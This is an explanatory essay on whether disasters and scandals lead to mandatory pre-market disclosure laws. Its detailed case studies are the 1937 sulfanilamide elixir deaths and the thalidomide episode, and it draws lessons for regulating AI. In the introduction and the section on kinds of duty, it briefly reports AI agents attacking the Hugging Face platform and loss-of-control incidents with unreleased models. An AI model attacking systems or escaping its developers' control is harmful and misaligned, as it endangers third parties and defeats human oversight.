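# Disasters, scandals and the origins of mandatory pre-market disclosure: drugs, securities, nuclear power, pathogens and AI

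## What counts as pre-market disclosure, and what would show that disasters cause it?

Pre-market disclosure is a legal duty to give the state or the public information about a product, plant, security or experiment before anyone sells, runs or begins it. In the United States, drug makers, companies that sell shares, builders of nuclear reactors and laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens all have some form of this duty, and laws of 2025 and 2026 have extended it to some AI developers. Accounts of where these laws came from usually begin with a disaster. A poisonous medicine killed about a hundred Americans in 1937, and Congress passed a new drug law the next year. The stock market crashed in 1929, and Congress began regulating securities sales in 1933. For reactors and pathogens, the disasters usually cited are the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the anthrax letters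 of 2001.

The general claim behind these accounts, that safety rules follow disasters, is close to a proverb. Critics of the Federal Aviation Administration call it a "tombstone agency", a nickname used in Origins' *Aviation Disasters that Improved Safety*, and AVweb's *In Case You Thought Airline Flying Was Always Safe, Consider 1958* treats it as common knowledge among pilots that their regulations are "written in blood". The historian Edward Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, gave older examples: mining accidents led to workplace safety rules in the nineteenth century, and railway accidents led to compulsory safety equipment. In political science, Carpenter and Sin's (2007) study of the 1938 drug law, *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, calls the idea a commonplace among scholars of regulation and a rival to capture theory, the view that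 regulation serves the industry it regulates. In the tragedy story, a dramatic event angers the public, and the anger pushes elected officials to act.

People in the AI debate now plan around this claim. Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* relays a conversation between the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the head of a leading AI company. The executive expected no effective government intervention until a "Chernobyl-scale disaster", and regarded that as the best case because the alternative was a larger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe later. Others hope a smaller incident will be enough. In September 2026, after AI agents built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, ten members of the House of Representatives urged their leaders to respond to "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur" (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan,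 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). Two months later, one bipartisan response was still an outline (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

The executive and the House members are both making predictions about how harm turns into law. Older industries supply most of the evidence.

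### Three kinds of duty

Pre-market disclosure laws require a company to disclose information before it goes to market, and then let it proceed. For example, a company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a document describing its business, finances and risks. The regulator can insist that the document be complete and honest, but it does not judge whether the shares are a good buy, so a company that admits to terrible prospects may still sell them.

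Pre-market approval is a rule that an activity may not begin until an authority permits it. In the United States, for example, a company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the evidence and approved the medicine.

Incident reporting means telling an authority about an accident or near miss after it has happened. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, no treaty required the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation before the Soviet government acknowledged the accident. An early-notification convention adopted later that year requires governments to give warning of nuclear accidents that may spread radiation across a border.

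These duties protect people in different ways. A disclosure helps only if somebody reads it and can act on it, as an investor can by declining to buy. Approval puts the burden on the firm and delays products, including those that turn out to be safe. An incident report comes too late to protect the first victims.

Several laws known as disclosure laws combine disclosure with approval. The American drug law of 1938, which followed the deaths of 1937, required manufacturers to file evidence of safety and then wait. They could sell the drug if the government did not object within a set period, so the law combined disclosure with a veto. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, is similarly mixed. According to Trahan's office, it would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be open about the systems' risks, submit to independent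 safety reviews and report dangerous incidents to the government. The reviews would amount to approval only if a bad result could stop a release.

"Pre-market" is also a loose word for some of these cases. Nobody sells a reactor to the public, and the duty to inform the regulator begins before construction. A laboratory that works with anthrax bacteria may never sell anything either, and its duty begins with possession. When the duty should begin is an open question for AI, because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. They asked for examination of models before deployment "both internally and externally".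 A duty that starts at the point of sale would not cover unreleased models. The signatories also distinguished the transparency that AI companies had offered voluntarily from binding standards. Voluntary publication is not pre-market disclosure in the legal sense, because the company can stop publishing at any time.

### Necessary, sufficient, or an accelerant

"Safety rules follow disasters" can mean at least three things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

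The strongest version of the claim is that no rule appears without a disaster. The executive in Russell's story believes something like this about AI. A single rule adopted without a prior disaster would refute this version. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, points to two possible counterexamples, the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty, which states negotiated before any major disaster in either place. But those are treaties between governments, so they do not settle whether a firm has ever had to disclose a hazard without a disaster first.

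The harder problem with claiming that disasters are necessary for pre-market disclosure is that "disaster" can be defined very broadly. Carpenter and Sin's examples of critical events in the literature include the Bhopal gas leak and the birth defects from thalidomide, but also Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* and a report by the campaigner Ralph Nader. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) note in *During Disaster* that one school of thought on policy change counts recessions and shifts in public opinion as "external shocks", and that another includes important court rulings. If a novel or a court ruling counts, almost every law follows some shock, and no case could disprove the claim. It therefore helps to distinguish disasters from scandals. A disaster causes many deaths or injuries, or very large losses, in a short time. A scandal is the exposure of concealment, fraud or neglect, and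 can happen without a disaster.

Few scholars would say outright that disasters are sufficient to produce new rules, but much talk about AI warning shots assumes it. The nuclear cases alone count against this claim. Chernobyl led to two binding conventions within five months. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same top rating on the international severity scale, but the international response was a non-binding action plan. DeLeo and colleagues observe that school shootings in the United States repeatedly capture attention but seldom change the law.

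For AI there is also a formal argument that a disaster would not be sufficient. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, as a contest in which each competitor compares the payoff from leading with the payoff from following. Because everyone bears the cost of a catastrophe, whoever causes it, that cost cancels out of the comparison. A warning shot that raises everyone's estimate of the cost therefore leaves the incentive to rush about the same, and a competitor that trusts its own system more than its rival's has a reason to go faster. The result applies to competitors, not legislatures. On the model's assumptions, fear alone would not slow the race, but a shock severe enough to make regulators impose liability would change the payoffs and could slow it.

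In the third reading, disasters speed up and reshape proposals that are already under consideration. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 fits this reading well. According to DeLeo and colleagues, it broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. This reading is modest but the hardest to test, because testing it requires guessing what would have happened to the proposal without the disaster.

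### Focusing events

In a 1984 book on how issues reach the government agenda, the political scientist John Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis, disaster or powerful symbol that gives a problem the push it needs to get officials' attention. Thomas Birkland later made the concept measurable. In his definition, which DeLeo and colleagues reproduce, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare; it does harm or reveals possible future harm; the harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community; and policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. The word "potential" is included because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get, and many disasters never change the agenda.

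DeLeo and colleagues tested COVID-19 against this definition. They counted how often the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record* mentioned outbreaks of several diseases between 1995 and 2020, and compared those counts with case numbers. The pandemic had a profound effect on both the press and Congress, but it did not meet the classic definition, because it was not sudden, experts had expected it, and it did not strike a particular place. Officials usually learn of slow harms through accumulating statistics. Thalidomide's birth defects also built up over years, and hidden trial results hurt patients nobody can identify. An event that kills nobody can still qualify if it reveals a future harm, so an AI warning shot could meet the definition.

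Sudden or severe events are more likely to influence policy, though their effect also depends on how people frame the cause and which agencies and statutes already exist. According to research that DeLeo and colleagues cite, single events tend not to create openings for new policy, which come more often from accumulated experience with the same problem. If this holds generally, a series of moderate AI incidents might matter more than the first spectacular one.

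### Policy windows

Attention alone is not enough to produce a statute. Kingdon's account of what else is needed grew out of the 1972 "garbage can" model of organisations. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) recounts that, in this model, people look for problems to fit their solutions as often as the reverse. Kingdon described three streams that run through politics more or less independently: problems, worked-out proposals, and politics in the ordinary sense of the public mood, the balance of parties and pressure from interest groups. A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. Somebody usually has to join them, and Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes them as spending time, energy and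 money on tying a solution they already favour to a problem that has just become prominent.

Attention often jumps to the next problem before anyone can consider options from scratch, so a proposal may have to exist before the problem becomes urgent (Cairney and Zahariadis 2016). Most windows of opportunity for new policy close unused, but the one for protecting the ozone layer did not. Two chemists proposed in 1974 that common industrial gases were destroying the layer, and the chemical industry fended off regulation for ten years. According to *The Option Space*, when scientists found the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, a United Nations body already had a framework for negotiation and the manufacturer DuPont had profitable substitutes. States signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Opponents of a rule can also use these windows. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an advisory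 report on AI regulation, includes cases in which oil and tobacco companies misrepresented critical data at such moments, though it does not assume that AI companies have the same motives.

One weakness of applying Kingdon's scheme to history is that it is easy to find a problem, a proposal and a mood behind any law once the law exists. A literature review quoted by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis also found that researchers use the scheme's terms but define them differently. The scheme is more useful as a list of things to look for than for making predictions.

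### Four questions for any case

Those things to look for reduce to four questions about a given law and the event that supposedly caused it:

1. What law already existed on the day of the event?
2. What draft or proposal was already pending?
3. Which clauses entered the text only after the event?
4. How much time passed between the event and the law?

If a strong duty to disclose already existed, the event cannot have created it. A draft that was already pending suggests that the event sped up the law and that the people who wrote the draft were also a cause. The question about clauses takes the most work to answer but is often the most informative, because legislators can use a disaster to pass a bill they already wanted, even if nothing in it would have prevented the deaths. A clause that appears only after the event and addresses how it happened is much better evidence that the event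 influenced the law.

The speed of a law has to be judged against how far the bill had advanced before the disaster. If it had already cleared most of its hurdles, the disaster may have saved only months, even if the law passed within a year. The early-notification convention scores high on the last two questions, because its central duty, to warn the neighbours, directly answered the Soviet silence, and it took less than half a year. It was helped by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already existed, had the Soviet Union as a member, and had staff who knew both reactors and treaty drafting.

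The answers should also record what kind of rule resulted. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues find in *Policy Shock* that some government responses to crises disguise inaction, while others strengthen incentives, require more transparency, reorganise agencies or tighten standards. A disaster can therefore lead to extensive legislation that requires no disclosure. A new statute also does not prove that anyone learned from the disaster. DeLeo and colleagues warn that many post-disaster laws only send more money to existing institutions.

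Even careful answers about the well-known cases cannot show how often disasters lead to laws. People remember the 1937 medicine because of the 1938 act. A poisoning that changed nothing is much less likely to be remembered, so a collection of famous cases will include too many disasters that led to laws. *The Option Space* chose cases that differ in how much international cooperation followed, including Three Mile Island, which led to no international agreement, but it still selected cases that were well documented and that people in AI governance already cited. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the historical study of past warning shots, and of what leads to effective change, among its open research questions.

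Estimating how often disasters change policy requires a list of disasters compiled without regard to what followed them. Birkland took a step toward this in *After Disaster* by starting from four types of event (earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents) and asking which of them changed policy. A few statistical studies have since tried to count the disasters that led to no policy change.

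## Why did the sulfanilamide deaths of 1937 lead to a filing duty for new drugs?

By 1937 American law already required makers of vaccines, serums and antitoxins to get a federal licence before selling them. Congress had introduced this rule in the Biologics Control Act of 1902, after thirteen children in St. Louis died in 1901 from diphtheria antitoxin contaminated with tetanus. *History of Federal Regulation* lists the act first among major American drug laws. For 35 years Congress did not extend the licensing rule to ordinary medicines, and it left the 1902 act unchanged when it rewrote drug law in 1938.

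Ordinary medicines came under the *Federal Food and Drugs Act 1906*, which punished violations after they happened. Officials analysed a product, and if they found a violation, the Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then housed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sent the facts to a federal prosecutor. Few things counted as violations. Hoge, writing as a lawyer for the medicine makers in *An Appraisal of the New Drug and Cosmetic Legislation*, described the old law as almost entirely negative. A firm had to declare alcohol, opium and a few other listed drugs on the label, and otherwise "silence brought immunity". A false promise of a cure broke the law only if the government could prove an intent to defraud. The maker of Banbar, a weed extract sold to diabetics, was tried under that clause and acquitted. The act required no safety test, so a lethal medicine was legal if it matched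 its stated strength and carried no false label.

### The bill before Congress

The FDA's chief, Walter Campbell, had wanted to replace the 1906 food and drug act for years. According to Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug*, his chance came in early 1933, when Rexford Tugwell, the new Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, sent back a routine letter about lead residues on fruit. Campbell went to explain the letter, described the other gaps in the act, and left with permission to draft a new one. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced the draft on 12 June 1933, though he later admitted that he had not read all of it.

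The drafters deliberately left out of the draft any duty to file something before selling a drug. Cavers, a law professor who advised them, explains why in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. They had been instructed to keep the FDA as a policing body that acted after the event. Cavers thought a licensing system would greatly increase protection if it could be made to work, but he was sure Congress would not have passed one, and he doubted that the science of the day could support it.

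Even the milder bill stalled. Its opponents had factories, shops or orchards in every congressional district, and newspapers and magazines feared for their advertising revenue. Makers of packaged medicines fought the FDA's power to seize a product in many places at once. The Federal Trade Commission, which already supervised advertising, lobbied to keep the FDA out of that field. Apple growers, who sprayed their fruit with lead and arsenic, wanted courts to be able to overrule the government's limits on poison residues. The Senate passed a heavily amended version in March 1937, and the House ended its session without acting on it.

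### The elixir

The S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, sold sulfanilamide, a new drug that was very effective against streptococcal infections. Patients took it as a tablet or powder, but in June 1937 a salesman reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid. The firm's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze. The product was 72 percent diethylene glycol, 16 percent water and 10 percent sulfanilamide, plus raspberry flavouring (Global Health NOW, *Elixir Sulfanilamide*). The company checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but did not test it on animals or search the medical journals, where earlier studies had reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys. In early September the firm began sending out 240 gallons in 633 shipments.

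*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), an article in the FDA's own magazine, describes how the deaths came to light and how the product was recalled. On 11 October, doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported several deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the solvent as the poison. The FDA learned of the deaths from a New York physician on 14 October. By then Massengill had telegraphed more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors to ask for the product back, but had not told them that it could kill. The FDA made the firm send a second message warning that the product might be "dangerous to life".

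Almost all the agency's 239 field inspectors and chemists joined the search. They worked through shipping records and thousands of order slips and traced the firm's 200 salesmen, one of whom revealed where his stock had gone only after the Texas authorities jailed him. A doctor in South Carolina told an inspector that he had given the medicine to five people and that none had died, but four had, and the inspector found a bottle with the doctor's label on one of the graves. The searchers recovered 234 gallons and one pint. The missing six gallons or so caused all the deaths, usually by kidney failure over one to three weeks. Junod cites an estimate that the full 240 gallons could have killed more than 4,000 people.

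Accounts of the death toll differ. TIME's *Fatal Remedy* reported 41 dead while the count was still rising, and Cavers, soon after the new act passed, gave "at least 73, perhaps over 90". *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995), a medical history, gives 105, which The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* divides into 71 adults and 34 children. Junod gives 107, as does Gaw's *Drugs that will take little lives* (2015). The suicide of the chemist Watkins does not explain the gap, because Gaw counts it separately as the 108th death. A few doubtful cases are a likelier explanation, since investigators had to attribute each death individually, in people who were already ill, from poor records and with some doctors hiding what they had prescribed. US Deadly Events' *Elixir Sulfanilamide poisoning due to addition of diethylene glycol* adds up state and local reports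 to get a range of 98 to 106, partly because Alabama's toll could be from nine to eleven. Gaw also describes the victims as mostly children, which the breakdown in The Scientist contradicts.

The FDA's legal power to seize the medicine depended on what the medicine was called. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none, so the label was false. Inspectors made 25 seizures on that charge. Ballentine notes that if Massengill had sold the same liquid as a "solution", the agency would have had no authority to take it back. The company paid a fine of about $26,000 for the false label, the largest ever under the 1906 act. Its owner said he felt no responsibility for the deaths.

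### What Congress added after the deaths

TIME reported that the stalled bill would have exposed Massengill to federal prosecution. That was probably true, since every version had banned drugs that were dangerous when used as the label directed, but prosecution would have come only after the harm. Cavers, who had reason to defend the bill, thought it "quite possible" that the disaster would have happened even if Congress had passed it. The FDA would have had stronger grounds to seize the bottles, but Massengill could still have shipped them untested. The clause on ingredients would not have revealed the solvent either, because by 1937 it covered only active ingredients and 19 named drugs, and diethylene glycol was neither.

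| Drug provision | Bills of 1933 to 1937 | Act of June 1938 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on drugs dangerous when used as labelled | In every version | Kept |
| Ingredients on the label | Full formula in 1933; by 1937 only active ingredients, with amounts for 19 named drugs | 1937 form kept |
| Directions and warnings on the label | In the first bill, with warnings left to regulation | Kept, with warnings compulsory |
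| FDA control of drug advertising | In the first bill and still pending in 1937 | Dropped |
| Safety evidence filed before sale | Absent | Section 505 |

The provision in the last row responded to the poisoning, and the bill had contained nothing like it before. Campbell used the publicity to argue for a law requiring all medicines to be safe when used as directed. Both houses of Congress asked the Secretary of Agriculture for a report on the deaths, and Gaw traces the redrafting of the bill to that report.

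Copeland introduced a separate measure on new drugs during the special session at the end of 1937. It would have barred any drug that was not generally recognised as safe unless the maker held a notice from the Secretary finding that it was "not unsafe for use". This amounted to pre-market approval, because a firm could not sell the drug if the Secretary did not respond. The Senate passed the measure without debate on 5 May 1938. Virgil Chapman, a representative from Kentucky, had introduced a fuller version in the House, and a House committee put his text, with minor changes, into the main bill. The final law allowed a firm to sell a new drug if it heard nothing from the Secretary.

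### How section 505 worked

Section 505 of the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) prohibited anyone from shipping a "new drug" across state lines unless an application for it was "effective". A drug was new if experts did not generally recognise it as safe for the use on its label, or if they had come to do so through testing but the drug had not yet had much ordinary use. Medicines already on the market under the 1906 act escaped the duty as long as their makers did not change what the label claimed about the conditions of use. The application had to contain:

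1. full reports of the investigations into whether the drug was safe;
2. a full list of its components;
3. a full statement of its composition;
4. a full description of how, and with what facilities and controls, the firm made and packed it;
5. samples of the drug and its components, if the Secretary asked for them;
6. specimens of the proposed labelling.

The application took effect automatically on the sixtieth day after filing. The Secretary could write to the applicant to postpone that date to as late as 180 days after filing, to allow more time for study. To refuse an application, the Secretary had to give notice and the opportunity for a hearing, then issue a formal order based on one of four findings: the firm's tests were inadequate; the results showed that the drug was unsafe or failed to show that it was safe; the manufacturing controls were too weak to preserve the drug's identity,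 strength, quality and purity; or the Secretary had too little information to decide. A refused applicant could go to court, but the court had to accept the Secretary's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them. If later experience showed that a drug was unsafe, the Secretary could suspend its application.

The 1938 filing duty was closer to notification, with a strong power to object, than to approval. Under the sixty-day rule, a drug whose file nobody had opened became legal to sell on the same day as one whose file the FDA had read and found convincing. *Part II*, the chapter on 1938 in the FDA's official history, describes the system as "pre-market approval of all new drugs". That description does fit the grounds for refusal, which put the burden of proof on the firm, because missing evidence was enough to keep a drug off the market. In 1962 the U.S. Congress replaced the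 sixty-day default with approval and added a test of effectiveness.

Firms also disclosed only to the government. The 1938 act made it a crime to reveal trade secrets from an application to anyone outside the department and the courts. It forbade firms to mention in labelling or advertising that an application was in effect, so a patient could not tell from the label whether anyone had filed safety evidence. The Secretary was to exempt drugs meant only for investigation by qualified experts, which let a firm send out a drug for testing before it had filed.

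Even so, section 505 addressed the way the elixir had killed people. Massengill would have had to report its safety investigations, and it had none. It would also have had to list the drug's components, including diethylene glycol. Section 505 is clearly a product of the deaths if the test is whether a clause appears only after the event and addresses the cause of the harm.

### Deaths, outcry, law

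*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, by Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin, uses the 1938 act to examine the common belief that regulation follows tragedy. It draws on Copeland's papers and on the records of the FDA, the American Medical Association and the congressional committees. The paper works from the political scientist Lawrence Rothenberg's version of this belief, which he traces back at least to the regulation scholars Marver Bernstein and Anthony Downs. Showing that a tragedy caused an outcry and that the outcry led to a law requires separate evidence for each step, and for 1938 the evidence is uneven.

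There was some public outcry, but it is harder to find than popular accounts suggest. Mothers of dead children wrote to President Roosevelt. One of them, Maisie Nidiffer, enclosed a photograph of her six-year-old daughter, which many newspapers printed, and the Secretary's report to Congress included both the letter and the picture. According to ACSH, an American group that writes on science and health, women's organisations rallied behind the strongest possible law. But these organisations were already active before the deaths. Fourteen national women's groups had prepared a detailed criticism of the weakened Senate bill in March 1937, six months before Massengill shipped the drug.

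The wider public seems hardly to have noticed the legislation. Cavers found that the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page only once in five years, in 1935, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the act passed, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of it. Cavers was a partisan who blamed the newspapers' advertising interests, so his explanation deserves some caution, but his count of front pages is easy to check. Many people must have known about the elixir, because newspapers and radio stations carried warnings. Few seem to have connected it with a bill in committee. Pressure for the law came mostly from people who already wanted it and could now cite the deaths.

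Some of that pressure may have been manufactured. Ruth Lamb, the FDA's chief education officer, had sold the film rights to her book about dangerous products. According to a story Junod found in Lamb's papers, a rumour spread near the end, when the bill seemed to be stalling, that Shirley Temple might play a child killed by the elixir. Lamb hinted that somebody had started the rumour to frighten the last opponents. Junod does not vouch for the story.

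The deaths removed resistance to the new-drug section, which the Senate passed without debate, but they seem to have had little effect on other disputes over food and drug regulation. In January 1938, three months after the recall began, the House voted 107 to 10 to leave food and drug advertising with the Federal Trade Commission, whose usual sanction was an order to stop. The Senate agreed in March. In the spring, apple growers persuaded a House committee to add a clause to the bill that let any of more than 80 district courts block a food or drug regulation. The Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, wrote that it would be better to keep the 1906 act than to pass the bill with that clause. The House passed it anyway on 1 June, and the bill survived because a conference between the two chambers softened the clause. Ballentine's statement that most of the arguments were over by 1937 is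 hard to reconcile with these disputes.

Junod and Cavers differ on whether a law would have passed without the elixir deaths. Junod is unsure that the bill could have passed without public support. Cavers thought there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass, because the industry wanted a weak law and feared that defeating the bill outright would alarm its customers and bring on another campaign. If Cavers was right, the deaths changed the date of the reform by an unknown amount. The filing duty seems to have depended more on the deaths. Its supporters had judged anything like it impossible in 1933, and older poisonings, such as the deaths and blindness caused by the slimming drug dinitrophenol, had not changed their minds. In terms of Kingdon's policy window, a proposal was ready for most of the act but not for the filing duty, its most important section. The duty could, however,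 be added as a clause to a bill that had already passed the Senate.

Roosevelt signed the act on 25 June 1938, 257 days after the first reports reached the American Medical Association and a little over nine months after the first shipments. Although the bill had been before Congress for five years, its new-drug section, section 505, became law about seven months after it was introduced. Congress gave firms a year to prepare for most of the act, but section 505 took effect on the day of signing, as did the bans on dangerous drugs and poisonous cosmetics.

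## What did thalidomide change in a law that already required filing?

Thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States, because the 1938 filing requirement gave one official grounds to hold it back. Yet within a year of the drug's withdrawal in Europe, Congress passed its strictest drug law up to that time. West Germany, where thalidomide injured thousands of children, did not require approval of new medicines until 1976.

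The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 as a sleeping pill called Contergan. It was sold without a prescription, and many women took it for nausea in pregnancy. The drug reached 46 countries, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, and its sellers advertised it as completely safe until it left the market in November 1961. Taken in early pregnancy, it damaged the limbs, face, eyes, ears and internal organs of the fetus. In *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*, Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn (2021) put the number of affected children at some 5,000 in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide, in addition to many deaths before birth.

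### The application of 1960

The William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA on 12 September 1960 for permission to sell thalidomide in the United States as Kevadon. Because the file contained glowing reports from Europe, the agency considered it routine and gave it to its newest medical officer, Frances Oldham Kelsey (Warsh, 2018). She was one of seven full-time and four part-time reviewers who handled every new-drug application in the country (WETA, *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, 2026). With so few reviewers, the FDA risked missing the sixty-day deadline, and Kelsey later recalled at least one drug that went to market because the deadline had passed (Smithsonian Magazine, *Woman Who Stood Between America and Epidemic Birth Defects*).

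At the end of the sixty days, Kelsey asked Merrell for "better evidence". She objected that Merrell had not proved thalidomide safe, though she did not necessarily think it was unsafe. The company's clinical reports were few and consisted largely of testimonials from doctors. Its rat studies showed a wide safety margin, but nobody had tested whether the rats absorbed the drug, and an unabsorbed drug would look harmless at any dose. In December 1960 a British medical journal published reports of nerve damage in patients who took thalidomide, which gave her another reason to wait.

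Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, pressed Kelsey with phone calls, letters and visits. West Germans were taking a million doses of thalidomide a day in 1960, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, and the American market was larger.

The 180-day limit on postponement would have expired in March 1961, but Kelsey avoided it by declaring the application incomplete. Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide* recounts that Merrell was still waiting in the autumn of 1961, while the German doctor Widukind Lenz was tracing the malformations to Contergan. Merrell withdrew its application once the danger became apparent. The FDA never reached a decision, although Smithsonian Magazine writes that Kelsey rejected the drug.

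The Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, a hostile account from a libertarian think tank, emphasizes this. It argues that the agency would probably have approved thalidomide eventually, because no reviewer had data linking it to birth defects. It also repeats a former colleague's story that Kelsey had mislaid part of the file. The story is second-hand, and it does not explain why the evidence she still had was so thin. The broader point is harder to dismiss. Seidman's 1977 essay *The Politics of Policy Analysis* attributed the escape to luck combined with a dedication that no system should assume in its officials.

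### Trials without notice

Merrell had sent more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to 1,200 doctors under the 1938 act's exemption for investigational drugs. According to Seidman, about 20,000 patients received them, and the doctors reported that 624 of these patients were pregnant. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental, and the FDA did not know how widely Merrell had distributed it.

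Seidman counts ten babies with malformations whose mothers took thalidomide from American sources in the first trimester. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* gives 17 births tied to the drug, a figure that probably includes births to women who had obtained it abroad. According to a review in Religion & Liberty Online, a later book by Jennifer Vanderbes finds that the drug harmed dozens of American children. Any exact figure is doubtful because records were loosely kept.

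The 1938 act had therefore kept thalidomide out of pharmacies while doing almost nothing to control how doctors tested it on their own patients.

### Kefauver's bill

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, began holding hearings on the drug industry in 1959, before Merrell applied. He thought that patients were paying too much and that advertising misled them. His bill would have shortened drug patents, curbed marketing and made firms prove that their drugs worked, but it lacked the votes. Clarke suggests in *50 Years Ago*, an FDA anniversary article, that the legislation might never have been proposed without Kelsey and two congressmen. The dates support a narrower claim, that Kelsey's story got a struggling bill passed.

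On 15 July 1962 the *Washington Post* published Morton Mintz's story of how Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the American market. Kefauver had worked to interest the press in the story. The FDA began a nationwide effort to recover the tablets, and President Kennedy warned Americans that they might have a dangerous drug in their medicine cabinets. According to the Cato Institute, Kennedy went from opposing Kefauver's bill to calling it too weak in a few weeks.

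Kefauver then added provisions that the FDA had drafted to prevent another thalidomide disaster. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, records that the bill had lost most of its clauses on price competition by the time it passed. Both houses approved the final text unanimously, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October 1962, 87 days after the *Post* story. Kefauver fits Kingdon's description of a policy entrepreneur, though he gave up much of his own proposal to get a law passed.

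### What the 1962 act changed

The *Drug Amendments of 1962* rewrote much of the 1938 act. Thalidomide supplied an argument for some clauses and only the votes for others.

| Subject | Before | After October 1962 | Bearing of thalidomide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of sale | Application took effect after 60 days unless the government objected | No sale without approval | Direct: Kevadon could have gone on sale by default |
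| Trials on people | Exempt from filing | Government may demand animal results first, plus records of the trial | Direct: 20,000 patients, no notice |
| Patient consent | No duty | Required, with exceptions | Direct: doctors could stay silent |
| Reports after approval | Almost no oversight | Firm must keep records and report clinical experience | Indirect: harm abroad emerged only in use |
| Effectiveness | No proof required | "Substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies | Carried through: the drug did sedate people |
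| Prescription advertising | No duty to summarise side effects | Brief summary of side effects and effectiveness | Carried through from Kefauver's concern with marketing |
| Drug names | Brand name could dominate the label | Generic name at least half as large as the brand name | Carried through |
| Manufacturing | FDA could not enforce good practice | Firms must follow it | Carried through |

The first change turned the filing duty into pre-market approval in the strict sense. The government had 180 days to approve an application or offer the firm a hearing. If it missed the deadline, the drug now stayed off the market.

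The text was weaker on human trials than later summaries suggest. It provided that regulations "may" require reports of animal tests before a drug went to patients, leaving that choice to the Secretary. The FDA used the power, and firms now had to file a plan of their trials before starting them. The consent clause was compulsory, and doctors had to certify to the drug's maker that they would tell patients about the experiment and obtain their agreement. But doctors could omit this where they thought it "not feasible" or contrary to the patient's interests, so one who feared upsetting an anxious patient could still have handed over Kevadon without saying it was experimental.

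The Cato Institute regards the 1962 amendments as opportunism, because thalidomide had a safety problem and Congress responded with a rule on effectiveness. That criticism is fair to the effectiveness clause, since a drug that had put millions of people to sleep might well have passed the new test. But Cato overlooks the clauses on approval and trials, which addressed the two ways thalidomide could reach Americans. The drug researchers Kennedy and Edwards, quoted in the same article, make a better objection. They argue that the amendments would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because laboratories did not commonly use the strain of rodent that would have revealed the damage, and a trial of ordinary size might have missed such a rare effect. If they are right, the 1962 act would have limited exposure to an untested drug without necessarily detecting what was wrong with it.

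### Britain and West Germany

In Britain the Distillers Company sold thalidomide from 1958 to 1961. Firms had to register new drugs with the Ministry of Health, but the main check on safety came after sale. The government responded in 1963 with a Committee on Safety of Drugs, which reviewed new products before marketing but relied on the industry's voluntary cooperation. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, report that little else changed for several years. Parliament passed the Medicines Act in 1968, but firms did not have to prove effectiveness until it took effect in 1971. Britain had thus reached roughly the American position of 1938 by 1963, and that of 1962 by 1971.

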